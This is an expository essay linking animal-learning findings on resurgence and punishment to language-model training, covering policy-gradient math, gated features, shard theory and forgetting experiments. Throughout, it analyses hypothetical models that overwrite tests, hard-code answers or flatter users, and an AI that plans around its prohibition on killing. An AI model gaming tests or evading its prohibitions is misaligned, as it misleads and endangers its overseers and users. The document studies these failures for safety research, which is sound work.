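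Resurgence may also depend on context in Bouton's sense. In a 2018 experiment summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, rats that had learned response 1 then had two kinds of session. In one, response 1 earned nothing and response 2 earned one food. In the other, response 1 was unavailable and response 2 earned a different food. Free food during the final test reduced the return of response 1 only if it was the food from the sessions in which response 1 had earned nothing. Both foods had come from response 2, so the difference is hard to explain with a theory based only on how well response 2 had been rewarded. It makes sense if the food reminded the rats of extinction, much as Broomer and Bouton treat recent pellets as a context. Shahan's group has since added this kind of learning to its theory.

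### Punishment with something else to do

The formula also suggests why punishment works better when the animal has another source of reward, since a large V2 reduces the old response's share even if the shock has barely changed V1. Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, examined this in rats that pressed a "seeking" lever to gain access to a "taking" lever, which delivered cocaine. In eight daily punishment sessions, a random half of the attempts ended in a half-second shock and no cocaine. Some of the rats could also poke their noses into a hole for sugar water at any time.

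When cocaine was the only reward available to rats with a short history of the drug, a shock for taking it suppressed their efforts less than a shock for seeking it. When sugar water was also available, the two punishments worked equally well. Without sugar water, punishment suppressed seeking less in rats that had had cocaine for six hours a day for about two weeks than in rats that had had it for one hour a day. Sugar water made punishment more effective in the six-hour rats, and the two groups then did not differ on average.

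A minority of rats, not visible in the average, still pressed the seeking lever more than 100 times a session. These rats were more common after six hours of cocaine a day, and the sugar water did not reduce their number. They worked for the sugar water as much as the other rats did, so indifference to sugar does not explain why they kept seeking cocaine.

Pelloux and colleagues never took the sugar water away, so their experiment tested suppression but not return. When rats have stopped seeking a drug through extinction, withdrawing the alternative reward brings some of the seeking back, as *Continuous nicotine exposure does not affect resurgence of alcohol seeking in rats* reports for alcohol. Shahan's group studied punishment combined with an alternative reward in a 2019 paper, *Resurgence of a Target Behavior Suppressed by a Combination of Punishment and Alternative Reinforcement*. Under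 the choice theory, the behaviour is likely to return in that case too, because removing the alternative lowers V2 whatever made the animal stop. The return should be larger if the shocks end at the same time, because a punished rat that tries the lever again would no longer be shocked.

### Thinning out rewards in clinics

A therapist who teaches a boy to ask for attention instead of hitting people then gradually answers fewer of his requests, which clinicians call schedule thinning. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* cites research in which problem behaviour resurged after as many as 76% of these reductions. The increase is often temporary, but the child or a carer can be injured even if it is brief.

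Using a less generous reward for the replacement from the start can limit the old behaviour's return. In the formula, a replacement worth 0.3 instead of 0.9 would hold the old behaviour at a share of 0.17, so the rise to 0.25 when V2 falls to 0.1 would be smaller. However, the old behaviour would happen more often during treatment, which may be unacceptable if the behaviour is hitting.

*Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* describes another method, which alternates "on" sessions, in which the new response is rewarded, with "off" sessions, in which neither response is. The learner then finds out that hitting doesn't work even when asking doesn't work either. In ordinary treatment a child can't learn this, because asking is always rewarded until the thinning begins. Off sessions can themselves provoke the old behaviour, so clinicians have reason to keep them short, but longer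 periods without reward generally make this kind of difference easier to learn.

### Replacing a behaviour in a language model

Resurgence in AI training would also have three phases. Suppose a language model is first rewarded for passing tests and learns to overwrite them when a programming task is too hard. Its developers then stop rewarding the overwriting, or penalise it, and reward the model for reporting that it could not finish. In a later round of training with a different aim, they no longer reward such reports. If the model starts overwriting tests again, although that is not rewarded either, its old behaviour has resurged.

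Some increase in the old behaviour is expected because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, so when one action becomes less likely, others must become more likely. Suppose that on hard tasks a model reports failure 75% of the time, overwrites tests 8% and does something else 17%. If training reduces the reports to 10% and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, overwriting rises to about 29%.

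Real training might turn out differently. Later training usually rewards some new behaviour, which could take up the freed probability, just as a pigeon might turn to a third source of food. An update that makes reports of failure less likely will also change other behaviour, because the same weights produce all of it, and could make cheating more or less likely.

Studies with pigeons, rats and people can suggest an experiment on language models but not its result. Overwriting tests would have to go unrewarded in the last phase, because a model rewarded again for cheating is relearning it. Training a reformed model on fresh examples of cheating therefore tests reacquisition, not resurgence. A second copy of the model should continue to be rewarded for reporting failure, to show how much cheating would have returned anyway. The experimenter should also track some misbehaviour that training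 never rewarded, just as Epstein's experiment with pigeons included a key that was never rewarded. If both kinds of misbehaviour grew in the same proportion, the model would only be spreading the probability freed from reporting failure over everything else. A disproportionate rise in overwriting would suggest a return to what it learned in the first phase.

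## What a penalty does to a policy-gradient learner

In the resurgence example, the model went back to overwriting tests because its honest reports became less likely and the freed probability spread proportionally over its other actions. Developers usually train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods, which use a slightly different rule for how one attempt changes the probability of every action. That rule determines where the probability goes after a penalty, and it explains why the penalty may leave part of a learned motivation in place.

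### Where the probability goes

A softmax policy gives each action a score, h, and converts the scores into probabilities, π:

πa = e^ha / (sum of e^h over all actions)

When the learner tries action a and receives an advantage A, the scores change by these amounts:

- action a: αA(1 − πa)
- every other action j: −αAπj

The step size, α, sets how much a single attempt counts. Suppose that a model has three ways of handling a hard programming task, and that it has just overwritten the tests and received an advantage of −1. With α = 1, its probabilities change like this:

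| Action | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the tests | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.44 |
| Hard-code the expected answers | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.44 |
| Solve the task | 0.10 | +0.1 | 0.12 |

The penalty reduced the probability of overwriting by 0.16, and 0.14 of that went to hard-coding, which is another way of cheating. Sharing the 0.16 in proportion to the alternatives' existing probabilities would have given hard-coding 0.12 and honest work 0.04. The penalty didn't indicate what the model should do instead, so most of the probability went to the alternative that was already likely. A single honest solution with an advantage of +1 would have raised the probability of honest work from 0.10 to 0.31.

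Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that, in the general case, a penalty raises the score of each untried action in proportion to its probability. A stronger penalty therefore concentrates the remaining probability more heavily on the most likely alternatives.

### Negative rewards, negative advantages and penalty terms

A policy-gradient update makes an action less likely when its advantage (the reward minus a baseline) is negative, even if the reward is positive. An answer that earns 0.5 when the baseline is 0.7 has an advantage of −0.2, so it becomes less likely. An answer that earns −0.5 when the baseline is −0.8 has an advantage of 0.3, so it becomes more likely.

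A penalty lowers the reward but does not guarantee a negative advantage. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.75 made cheating less likely because the penalised answer earned 0.25, which was below the baseline of 0.6. On a task so hard that honest attempts nearly always fail, the baseline might be 0.1. The same answer would then have an advantage of +0.15, and training would reinforce cheating despite the penalty.

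Subtracting the same constant from every reward has no lasting effect, because the baseline falls by the same amount. If every reward drops by 0.3, a reward of 0.5 against a baseline of 0.7 becomes 0.2 against 0.4, and the advantage is still −0.2. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the general proof that a baseline does not change the average update. For a softmax policy it comes down to a cancellation. If every action receives the same advantage A, the average change in the score of action a is

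πa × αA(1 − πa) − (1 − πa) × αAπa = 0

The first term is what happens when the learner tries a, and the second is what happens when it tries something else.

Han and Hu also describe an exception. The copy of the model that generates answers often differs slightly from the copy in training. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each answer by the ratio of the probabilities the two copies assign to it. Many systems cap that ratio to keep training stable. Capping makes the cancellation inexact, so subtracting a constant from every reward can change what the model learns.

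### When all reward stops

A rat presses less when the pellets stop, but a policy-gradient learner that stops earning reward gets no signal to change. Many systems calculate each attempt's advantage by subtracting a baseline, the average reward for a group of attempts at the same prompt, and then dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. If every attempt earns 0, the baseline is 0 and so is every advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says such a group "has zero spread and teaches nothing". A model that cheated in 90% of its answers before the reward stopped would still cheat in about 90% of them afterward.

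If the baseline adjusts slowly instead, every attempt has a negative advantage for a while. These updates shift the probabilities slightly at random, but on average they cancel, as just shown. The simpler actor-critic example with the dogs changed only the preference for the chosen response, so a missing pellet did weaken pressing in that example.

For a real rat, pressing takes effort and the box offers other things to do, so unrewarded pressing is worse than the alternatives. A network would also change if something still favoured the alternatives. For example, many systems add a small penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. That penalty would keep acting after the reward stopped and could slowly undo the behaviour.

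A behaviour declines if it alone stops earning reward. Suppose a model cheats 80% of the time and solves the task honestly the other 20%, and both used to earn 1. If cheating now earns 0, the baseline settles at 0.2, so cheating has an advantage of −0.2 and honest work has an advantage of +0.8. If the developers instead keep the reward of 1 for cheating but subtract a penalty of 1, the advantages are the same. Broomer and Bouton's rats relearned at different speeds after punishment and extinction. A network that never receives its reward as input can't show that difference, because both procedures give it the same update.

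### Why the pressure fades

Penalties for a behaviour become rarer as the behaviour does. To see how quickly the pressure against it fades, suppose that the model cheats with probability p and receives a reward of −1 for cheating and 0 for honest work.

Each time the model cheats, the score for cheating falls by α(1 − p) and the score for honest work rises by the same amount. The gap between them therefore moves by 2α(1 − p). The model cheats in only a share p of its attempts, so the average movement per attempt is 2αp(1 − p). Moving the gap by a small amount changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount, which gives

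average change in p per attempt = −2αp²(1 − p)²

When p is small, this is close to −2αp². A quantity that shrinks in this way follows p ≈ 1/(2αt), where t is the number of attempts so far. With α = 0.1 and a model that starts out cheating half the time, the full equation gives:

| Attempts | Chance of cheating | Penalties received so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 6.4% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.53% | 31 |
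| 10,000 | 0.05% | 43 |

The learner receives 18 penalties in the first 100 attempts and about 12 in the last 9,000. The chance of cheating keeps falling but never reaches zero, and doubling the penalty only halves the long-run chance of cheating. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation helps in a similar way. If one attempt in a group of eight cheats, its advantage becomes about −2.6 instead of −0.9, but a group with no cheating still produces no penalty.

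The same factor of p slows the learning of rare good behaviour. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a paper on training models for a specialist field, describes how updates with this factor shrink to almost nothing when p is tiny. For answers supplied by a teacher model, it changes the update rule to remove the factor.

Developers can also remove the factor from penalties by penalising examples of cheating from a fixed collection instead of waiting for the model to cheat. Each example then moves the gap by about 2α, however rare cheating has become. At α = 0.1, a hundred examples would make an already small probability of cheating nearly 500 million times smaller.

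This much pressure can cause damage. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes training Llama 3 8B, an open model, to solve school maths problems using answers that the current model had not produced. The basic policy-gradient method did worse the more the source of the answers differed from the current model, and the paper traces the problem to the negatively rewarded answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds a similar problem in models that process images and text, where penalising a response that was already unlikely can produce a disproportionately large and noisy update.

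### A feature behind a gate

So far the model has had one score for each action, but a network calculates its scores from internal features, and the same feature can influence behaviour in many contexts. Suppose that one feature pushes a model towards passing checks by any available means, and that a gate determines how much of the push gets through in each context:

score for cheating − score for honest work = v × g − 4

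Here v is the strength of the feature and g is the gate, which runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The 4 stands for the network's other reasons to work honestly. At first v is 8 and the gate is 0.88 in every context, so the model cheats 95% of the time. The developers then penalise cheating on programming tasks only.

Closing the gate for programming is enough to stop the penalties. With g at 0.05, almost none of the push gets through, and the feature can stay strong. But training does not choose between the gate and the feature. It changes both, each in proportion to its influence on the score. If the gate is g = 1/(1 + e^−u), with u as the adjustable setting, the influences are:

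- strength of the feature, v: g
- setting of the gate, u: v × g × (1 − g)

At the start, these are 0.88 and 0.84, so the two change at about the same speed. They are 0.5 and 1.7 when the gate is half closed, and 0.05 and 0.28 when it is nearly closed. A closing gate therefore protects the feature behind it, because a feature that barely affects the score receives almost no correction.

If training continues in small steps until the model cheats on only 2.4% of programming tasks, v falls from 8 to 6.3. In a context where no one penalised cheating, such as filling in a spreadsheet, the model still cheats 82% of the time. The table shows what happens if the developers penalise cheating in more contexts, each with its own gate, until it falls to 2.4% in all of them:

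| Contexts with penalties | Strength of the feature afterwards | Cheating in a context without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 95% |
| One | 6.3 | 82% |
| Two | 4.1 | 40% |
| Three | 1.3 | 6% |

These results depend on how many different contexts the penalties cover. The size of the penalty does not affect them, because a larger penalty speeds up the change in the feature and the gate equally.

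The feature would also shrink if the network could not tell the contexts apart. With the gate stuck at 0.88, the only way to stop the cheating is to reduce v to about 0.3, which stops it everywhere. A gate that starts almost fully open has a similar effect, because 1 − g is then tiny and the gate hardly moves. At g = 0.99, the feature would at first shrink about twelve times as fast as the gate setting. The common practice of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, would also shrink the feature unless rewards in other contexts kept strengthening it.

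These numbers are invented, and a large network has many overlapping features and gates. If programming and spreadsheets shared part of a gate, penalizing cheating in one would also reduce it in the other. The example shows only that ordinary training can stop the penalized behavior and leave most of a learned motivation in place.

### What can come back in a fixed network

Once training ends, a network's output depends only on its weights, its input and the random sampling of words. Storing the network for a month changes none of these. Shahan and Craig's weighting rule produces spontaneous recovery because each memory's influence depends on its age. A network's weights store only the sum of its updates, with no record of when each was made, so time alone cannot change the updates' relative influence.

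A tester could still mistake chance for recovery. A model that cheats in 2.4% of its answers has about a 30% chance of not cheating at all in a sample of 50. If the tester checks 1,000 answers a month later and finds 24 that cheat, the behaviour may seem to have returned even though its rate never changed.

Language models also form a temporary memory of the text they are reading, and an extinguished response could in principle recover in this memory within one long input. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) studied this in linear transformers, a simplified relative of the usual language-model design. In one version, the rule that updates the memory is identical to Rescorla and Wagner's. Qiao proved that an extinguished response can't recover in a single such memory if the later inputs are unrelated to the signal.

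Qiao then trained 60 small networks. An early test seemed to show a recovery of about 8% of the original response, but this fell to 0.29% after Qiao controlled for a general bias towards the earlier outcome and for test positions that did not appear in training. The networks had at most two layers. The proof does not extend to the kind of attention that most language models use, because it has no exact equivalent among the learning rules.

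Renewal needs no change in the weights. The gated network cheats on 2.4% of programming tasks but 82% of spreadsheet tasks, so a tester can see the behaviour return just by changing the task.

Reacquisition does change the weights, but it can be rapid. Suppose that before anyone rewarded cheating, the model cheated once in 100,000 attempts. At α = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for cheating, it would need about 500,000 attempts to reach a cheating rate of 50%. If 10,000 attempts with penalties then lowered the rate to 0.05%, restoring the reward would return it to 50% in about 10,000 attempts. Relearning is fifty times faster because the penalties' effect faded long before cheating became as rare as it was at first.

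Showing the model examples of cheating would be faster still. An outside example changes the scores no matter how unlikely the model was to produce it, so about 43 examples would undo the effect of 10,000 attempts with penalties.

The surviving feature is another reason to expect rapid reacquisition, since the network has to reopen a gate but not rebuild the feature. But a nearly shut gate responds weakly to training, so it may reopen slowly at first. As with Bouton's animals, slow relearning would not show that the original learning was gone.

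### Penalties in language-model training

A language model's answer is a series of choices among tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the basic method, every token in a penalised answer gets the same penalty, including the harmless ones. All the choices also depend on the same weights, so a penalty on one word affects other words with similar internal representations.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines how direct preference optimization can make a preferred answer less likely. The method trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to widen the gap between their probabilities. The gap can widen even if both probabilities fall, and the paper calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". In one experiment, the researchers trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the reply to a single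 prompt. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

A simplified version of their explanation places the three words on a scale from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the model in the direction of their difference, (−1) − (−2) = +1, which is towards the positive end. Each word gains or loses in proportion to its position, so "Never" loses most, "No" loses less and "Yes" gains. The gap widens as intended, but the model now answers "Yes" instead of "No".

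The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. The training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, and the probability went to harmful answers that were not in the pairs. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs whose answers had the most distinct internal representations, the refusal rates no longer dropped.

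Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models on maths problems using only rewarded answers or only penalised ones. With penalties alone, the reward of Qwen3-8B-Base fluctuated without steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled text. They attribute the garbling to repeated penalties, which kept moving probability away from the likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. With rewards alone, the same model learned to guess answers without working them out.

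Penalties alone also kept the models' choices more varied than rewards alone did. This is consistent with the proof by Yeo and colleagues that penalties concentrate probability, because that proof concerns only the actions that the model did not try. In the example above, the three probabilities became more even after the penalty on the most likely action. If the model had instead tried the least likely action and received the same penalty, the probabilities would have become less even, going from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. Tang and colleagues likewise found that stronger penalties widened the model's choices when applied to likely tokens and narrowed them when applied to unlikely tokens.

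Choosing how strongly to weight the penalties is therefore a practical problem. *EAPO* (2026), on open-ended question answering, reports that multiplying the weight of penalised answers by five gave the highest reward, but also large fluctuations late in training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that in direct preference optimization, the push away from rejected answers did not clearly shape behaviour on the kind of data used in training, but did shape it later on other kinds of data. This suggests that penalties can have effects well outside the context in which the model receives them, which is some evidence against a simple reading of the gate example.

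Yeo and colleagues tried to target the penalties better. They took wrong answers to maths problems and had the model try again from different points in them. Qwen3-4B-Base reached the right answer 7% of the time when it restarted just before a stretch where it had been confident, compared with 16% just before a stretch where it had been uncertain. They therefore shifted the penalties towards the confident tokens and the rewards towards the uncertain ones. Average accuracy on six sets of problems was 31% with this method, compared with 24% when every token shared the reward or penalty equally.

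They also measured how often the trained models repeated the original model's confident but wrong approaches. The rate was 34% after ordinary training and 24% after training with the redirected rewards and penalties. Many of these mathematical mistakes survived training that penalised wrong answers throughout, even though a model may have no particular drive to make them.

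## Shard theory's argument that prohibitions are fragile

In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, imagines trainers who put an AI in realistic situations where it can kill someone and penalise it whenever it does. He supposes that this works, and the AI acquires a strong influence against killing that is active in many situations. Turner thinks that even this prohibition would be fragile, and that trainers should instead train the AI to want to protect people.

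### Why a taste for juice grows

Shard theory starts from the idea that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, giving them more influence in similar situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

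Turner's example is a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Next, the juice is off to one side, and she happens to turn, sees it and drinks, so she learns to turn towards juice. Later she is further away, wanders until she reaches the juice, and learns to go to it when she knows it is nearby. Eventually she can make plans that combine juice with other things she likes, such as seeing friends. At each stage, her taste for juice leads her to another reward that strengthens it. Turner calls an influence that reinforces itself in this way self-chaining.

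A prohibition on killing has an effect only when the AI is about to kill. If the AI then refrains, avoiding the expected penalty may strengthen the prohibition slightly. But refraining does not lead the AI to new situations that would strengthen the prohibition further. Turner therefore expects it to stay "stubby" and not develop into something that makes plans or shapes what kind of agent the AI becomes.

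Suppose that one of the AI's other motivations is to make paperclips, and that some ways of making more paperclips would kill people. The AI would probably reject a plan to delete the prohibition, because it would predict more killing and the prohibition would count against the plan. But it might adopt a plan to replace its control software with a faster version, even one that lacked the prohibition, as long as it thought of the plan only as a way to speed up production. Turner worries that the other motivations will favour plans in which killing is not a prominent feature, so the prohibition never becomes active.

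A planner that rejects every plan that triggers the prohibition and keeps searching will end up with one that doesn't, even if the AI never intends to deceive itself. Similarly, a penalty for overwriting tests can move a model towards hard-coding the answers.

Turner presents the claim that the prohibition stays simple as a guess based on intuition, and he reports no experiment.

### How far back a value spreads

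A small calculation supports part of the intuition. Suppose a learner values each situation by the best thing it can do there, and counts a reward as worth 10% less for each step it has to take first. Drinking juice is worth 1, killing is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. The last column assumes that the learner accidentally kills a fifth of the time when it tries to refrain.

| Situation | Juice | Killing, when refraining always works | Killing, when refraining sometimes fails |
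|---|---|---|---|
| At the place itself | 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 |
| One step away | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The value of juice spreads back along every route that leads to it, so the learner has a reason to get better at finding juice from far away. But the penalty for killing does not spread back if the learner can always refrain at the last moment. If accidents happen, the penalty spreads back one step, which gives the learner a reason to turn back earlier. It spreads no further because turning back is safe.

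A commenter on Turner's post reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much the agent's choices affect its reward, which the commenter calls "policy-caused variance". An agent that can easily avoid killing gets a reward of 0 whatever else it does. A positive value can stop growing for the same reason. Someone who always carries a juice dispenser always has juice, and someone in a desert never does, so neither gets any reinforcement for looking for it. On this view, whether outcomes depend on the agent's skill matters more than whether the trainers used rewards or penalties.

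Other commenters compare juice with mouldy food. Avoiding mouldy food can take several steps of planning, such as throwing out old food, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them. One commenter suggests that a prohibition on killing might also become sophisticated in a world where it was easy to kill people by accident. The writer of a reply objects that the prohibition would still not lead the agent to seek out more situations in which to refrain from killing, but admits to not being able to say exactly what the difference is.

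The table partly supports both sides. A prohibition develops until the agent reaches a situation where it can reliably stay out of trouble. A car driver never reaches one, so "don't hit anyone" has to develop into checking mirrors, slowing down near schools and guessing what a cyclist will do next. An AI that controlled traffic or a hospital's drug supply would be in the same position. Turner's argument is stronger for an AI that rarely comes near the forbidden act, since it would get little practice at recognising the act in an unfamiliar form.

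### Weakening an old influence or building an opposing one

Turner's thought experiment begins with the prohibition already in place, so it does not specify whether the penalties weakened the influence that had made the AI kill, or left it intact and created a new one that opposes it.

Shard theory allows for learned motivations to be either weakened or only suppressed. *Shard Theory* describes rewards and penalties as events that reinforce or "anti-reinforce" the computations in a network, which suggests that penalties weaken those computations. A reply under Turner's post holds that negative reward weakens the same circuits that positive reward would have strengthened. The overview also describes a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar. His urge to drink stays intact while other influences keep him away from anything to do with alcohol, and it takes over when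 he meets a reminder of it.

Ordinary training can do both at once, as a simple model shows:

score for the bad act − score for the alternative = v − s × b

Here v is the strength of the old influence, b is the strength of a new restraint, and s is how strongly the network registers the cue that activates the restraint, such as a sign that someone could die. At first v is 4 and b is 0, so the learner commits the bad act 98% of the time. Each penalty lowers v by k and raises b by s × k, because training changes each setting in proportion to its effect on the score. Training stops when the learner commits the bad act 1.8% of the time, which happens when the difference in scores reaches −4.

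| Strength of the cue, s | Old influence afterwards, v | Restraint afterwards, b | Bad act when the cue is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | −2.4 | 3.2 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 92% |

A negative v means that what used to favour the act now discourages it. All four learners behave identically in training, yet the first has lost the old influence and the last has kept more than half of it. The stronger the cue, the more of the suppression comes from the restraint. A language model is trained on a lot of text about forbidden acts before anyone penalises it, so it may register such cues strongly, but this is a guess. The restraint protects the old influence only by making the bad act, and so the penalties, rarer. Unlike the gate in the earlier example, it does not make the old influence less sensitive to each penalty.

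The AI in Turner's example may have no urge to kill. It may kill because it has learned to make paperclips and has learned that killing sometimes helps. Penalties for killing may weaken both, but rewards for making paperclips harmlessly will restore the drive to make them, as the trainers intend. Even if the penalties completely removed the learned link between paperclips and killing, an AI that can plan might work out again that killing helps. Turner's worry about the other motivations therefore partly holds even if penalties weaken what they punish.

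An experimenter could test what the penalties did by disabling the new restraint and seeing whether the behaviour returns. The experiments that silenced the amygdala in punished rats come close to this, because the rats then pressed for cocaine in the chamber where pressing had brought shocks. It would also help to measure a behaviour that comes from the same old influence but was never penalised. Suppose that a model both overwrites tests and flatters its users because it pursues approval by any means. If penalties for overwriting also reduced the flattery, that would suggest they had weakened the pursuit of approval. If the flattery stayed the same, a restraint specific to tests would be more likely. Neither result would be conclusive, because a general restraint could also reduce both behaviours, much as fear of the box makes a rat do less of everything.

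One commenter at first sees no principled difference between rewards and penalties, since adding the same amount to every option leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The commenter then decides that the sign matters, because an agent has a reason to seek out a choice between two actions if at least one is good, and to avoid the choice if both are bad. A reply suggests that this reasoning holds only for an agent that has already found the best policy, and that during learning, rewards and penalties can affect whether the agent comes to pursue juice in general. In policy-gradient training, though, the sign of the advantage matters, not that of the reward, so a penalty that leaves an answer above the baseline still strengthens whatever produced it.

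### Prohibitions that last

The most common objection from everyday life is that people do keep prohibitions for decades. One commenter describes learning in preschool not to threaten other children, because they would refuse to play, and a few years later not to lie, because people stop believing liars. The rule against lying became "a practically holy commandment", and the commenter later found more reasons for it in Richard Feynman's advice about scientific honesty, in fiction and in game theory.

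This is one person's memory, but it counts against the claim that prohibitions stay simple. The best reply is that this prohibition lasted because it became connected to things the commenter wanted, such as being trustworthy and doing good science. Turner similarly remarks that moral rules seem most durable to him when their consequences also justify them. If so, trainers might make a prohibition last by giving the AI reasons for it, without replacing it with a wish to protect. But the reply also implies that something that began as a penalty can grow in the way that Turner reserves for positive values.

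Solomon's dogs are harder for Turner's argument to explain, because they kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped, and nothing suggests that their avoidance had become part of a larger plan. Turner could answer that the dogs had no reason to stay where they were, whereas the AI he imagines still has a reason to kill, just as hungry rats had a reason to return to the lever. But Whiting and Mowrer's rats, which had another route to food, never returned to the punished one. Whether an AI's prohibition lasts may therefore depend on how much the AI would gain by breaking it. If it can make nearly as many paperclips without harming anyone, even a simple prohibition might hold for a long time.

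Animal experiments cannot settle whether an AI would find a way around its prohibition, because a rat can't redescribe pressing the lever as something else. A capable planner may be able to get the same result as the prohibited act through another act that its trainers never penalised.

### Doubts about shards

Leon Lang questions the theory behind the argument in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023). He takes shards to be, roughly, whatever context-dependent computations steered the learner towards reward in the past. Lang agrees that reinforcement learning produces such computations, and thinks the idea makes testable predictions about people. For a network trained with policy gradients, however, he finds the definition so broad that he struggles to derive a prediction that is both surprising and falsifiable. He adds that Turner himself has said that calling shard theory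 a theory may have been a mistake.

The experimental evidence is thin. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to find where a small game-playing agent stored its goals and to make it pursue different ones. The attempt found no general goal-directed reasoning that could be redirected. It did find reflexes tied to particular goals, and some of those reflexes could be partly redirected. One would expect this result if the agent had context-dependent habits but nothing as sophisticated as the planning that Turner attributes to a mature taste for juice. A toy agent may be too small to develop such planning.

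In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion about models that write out their reasoning before they answer, one contributor thinks the theory describes fairly well how people usually behave and how current language models make decisions. But the same contributor calls it "dangerously incomplete" and thinks its conclusions about alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) are largely wrong.

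Turner's argument would still apply to a network without neatly separate shards, provided that the motivations behind the forbidden act survived the penalties and the restraint depended on recognising the act. But if the influences on the network's behaviour overlap heavily, a penalty for one act will also change others, as when training models to prefer one refusal to another made them refuse less. Penalties could then weaken the old motivations more than Turner assumes, or damage useful ones.

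### Training a wish to protect

Turner's proposal raises the question of how a wish to protect differs from a prohibition. One commenter suggests that not wanting to kill only rules out plans, whereas wanting not to kill can also generate them. Another replies that the two phrases mean the same thing in ordinary English. Whatever the wording, the distinction matters for training. An AI rewarded only for refraining has no reason to look for danger, while one rewarded for noticing a gas leak and warning people gets practice at finding harm before it happens. The second AI might then notice that the faster control software in the paperclip factory would put people at risk.

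But the AI's other motivations could also get around a wish to protect people, by favouring plans in which nobody appears to need protection. A protective AI is more likely to check whether anyone does, but it can still be wrong. It could also restrict people's freedom for their own safety, or kill one person to save five, which a plain prohibition on killing would forbid. Turner's argument is therefore a better reason to add a protective motivation than to leave out the prohibition.

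## A language model that stops using rules it still represents

Turner could only guess what remains in a network after training stops a behaviour. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this for the rules of an artificial language, which are simpler than motivations. They taught small language models the language, then trained them further on text that used only some of its rules, without penalising the others. The models soon stopped using the missing rules but could interpret them for far longer.

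This is about as close as language-model training comes to extinction, though the match is loose. The models learned to predict text that used the remaining rules, which made the missing rules less likely. In that respect they were more like Leitenberg's rats, which stopped pressing one lever while they earned food on another.

### A language with eight rules

The artificial language is a grammar in which hidden symbols expand into other symbols until only letters are left. A tiny version has these rules:

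| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| X | P Q | P P |
| Y | Q P | Q Q |
| P | a b | c d |
| Q | b a | d c |

Every sentence starts as X or Y. If X becomes P Q, P becomes "cd" and Q becomes "ba", the sentence is "cdba". The eight rules together allow 16 sentences, but the kept rules allow only "abba" and "baab". "ab" and "cd" are synonyms because P can become either.

In the main experiment, each sentence had 16 letters and four levels of rules. Every level had 24 symbols with six expansions each, which allows about 11 trillion sentences. A transformer (the usual design for language models) with 12.6 million weights learned the language by predicting the next letter in 128 million sentences. Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training for up to 10 million steps on text from the reduced language.

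### Writing the rules and reading them

As this second stage went on, they measured three things:

- how often the model used a deleted rule when it wrote sentences of its own
- how similar its internal activity was when they replaced part of a sentence with a deleted synonym, such as "cd" for "ab"
- how well it predicted the last letter of a sentence when the earlier part contained deleted rules but the ending followed kept ones

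The tiny language shows why the last test matters. Under the kept rules, P and Q always alternate, so a model that still reads "cd" as P should continue with "ba", whereas a model that can no longer read "cd" has no way to choose between "ba" and "ab".

Before the rules were deleted, the model used them half the time. Afterwards their share fell quickly to near zero at every level and stayed there. The internal similarity between synonyms, however, stayed close to its maximum of 1, and the model still predicted accurately when the context contained deleted rules. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more training, at about the same time. For a long period in between, the model treated "cd" and "ab" as equivalent but almost never wrote "cd".

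Luo and colleagues also gave the model the first half of a sentence from the original language and let it write the rest. The model used almost only kept rules in its half, although the half it had read often contained deleted ones. A rat's old behaviour can return when the rat is put back in the training chamber, but seeing the original kind of text again did not revive the model's old behaviour, even though the model could still read that text.

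### Why one change is fast and the other slow

The two changes respond differently to the step size α, or learning rate. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm that moves each weight by roughly α at every step, however strong the signal is. If the signal keeps pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of αt in t steps. If the signal is random, many of the steps cancel out and the distance is only about α√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore:

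- with a steady signal: d/α
- with a random signal: (d/α)²

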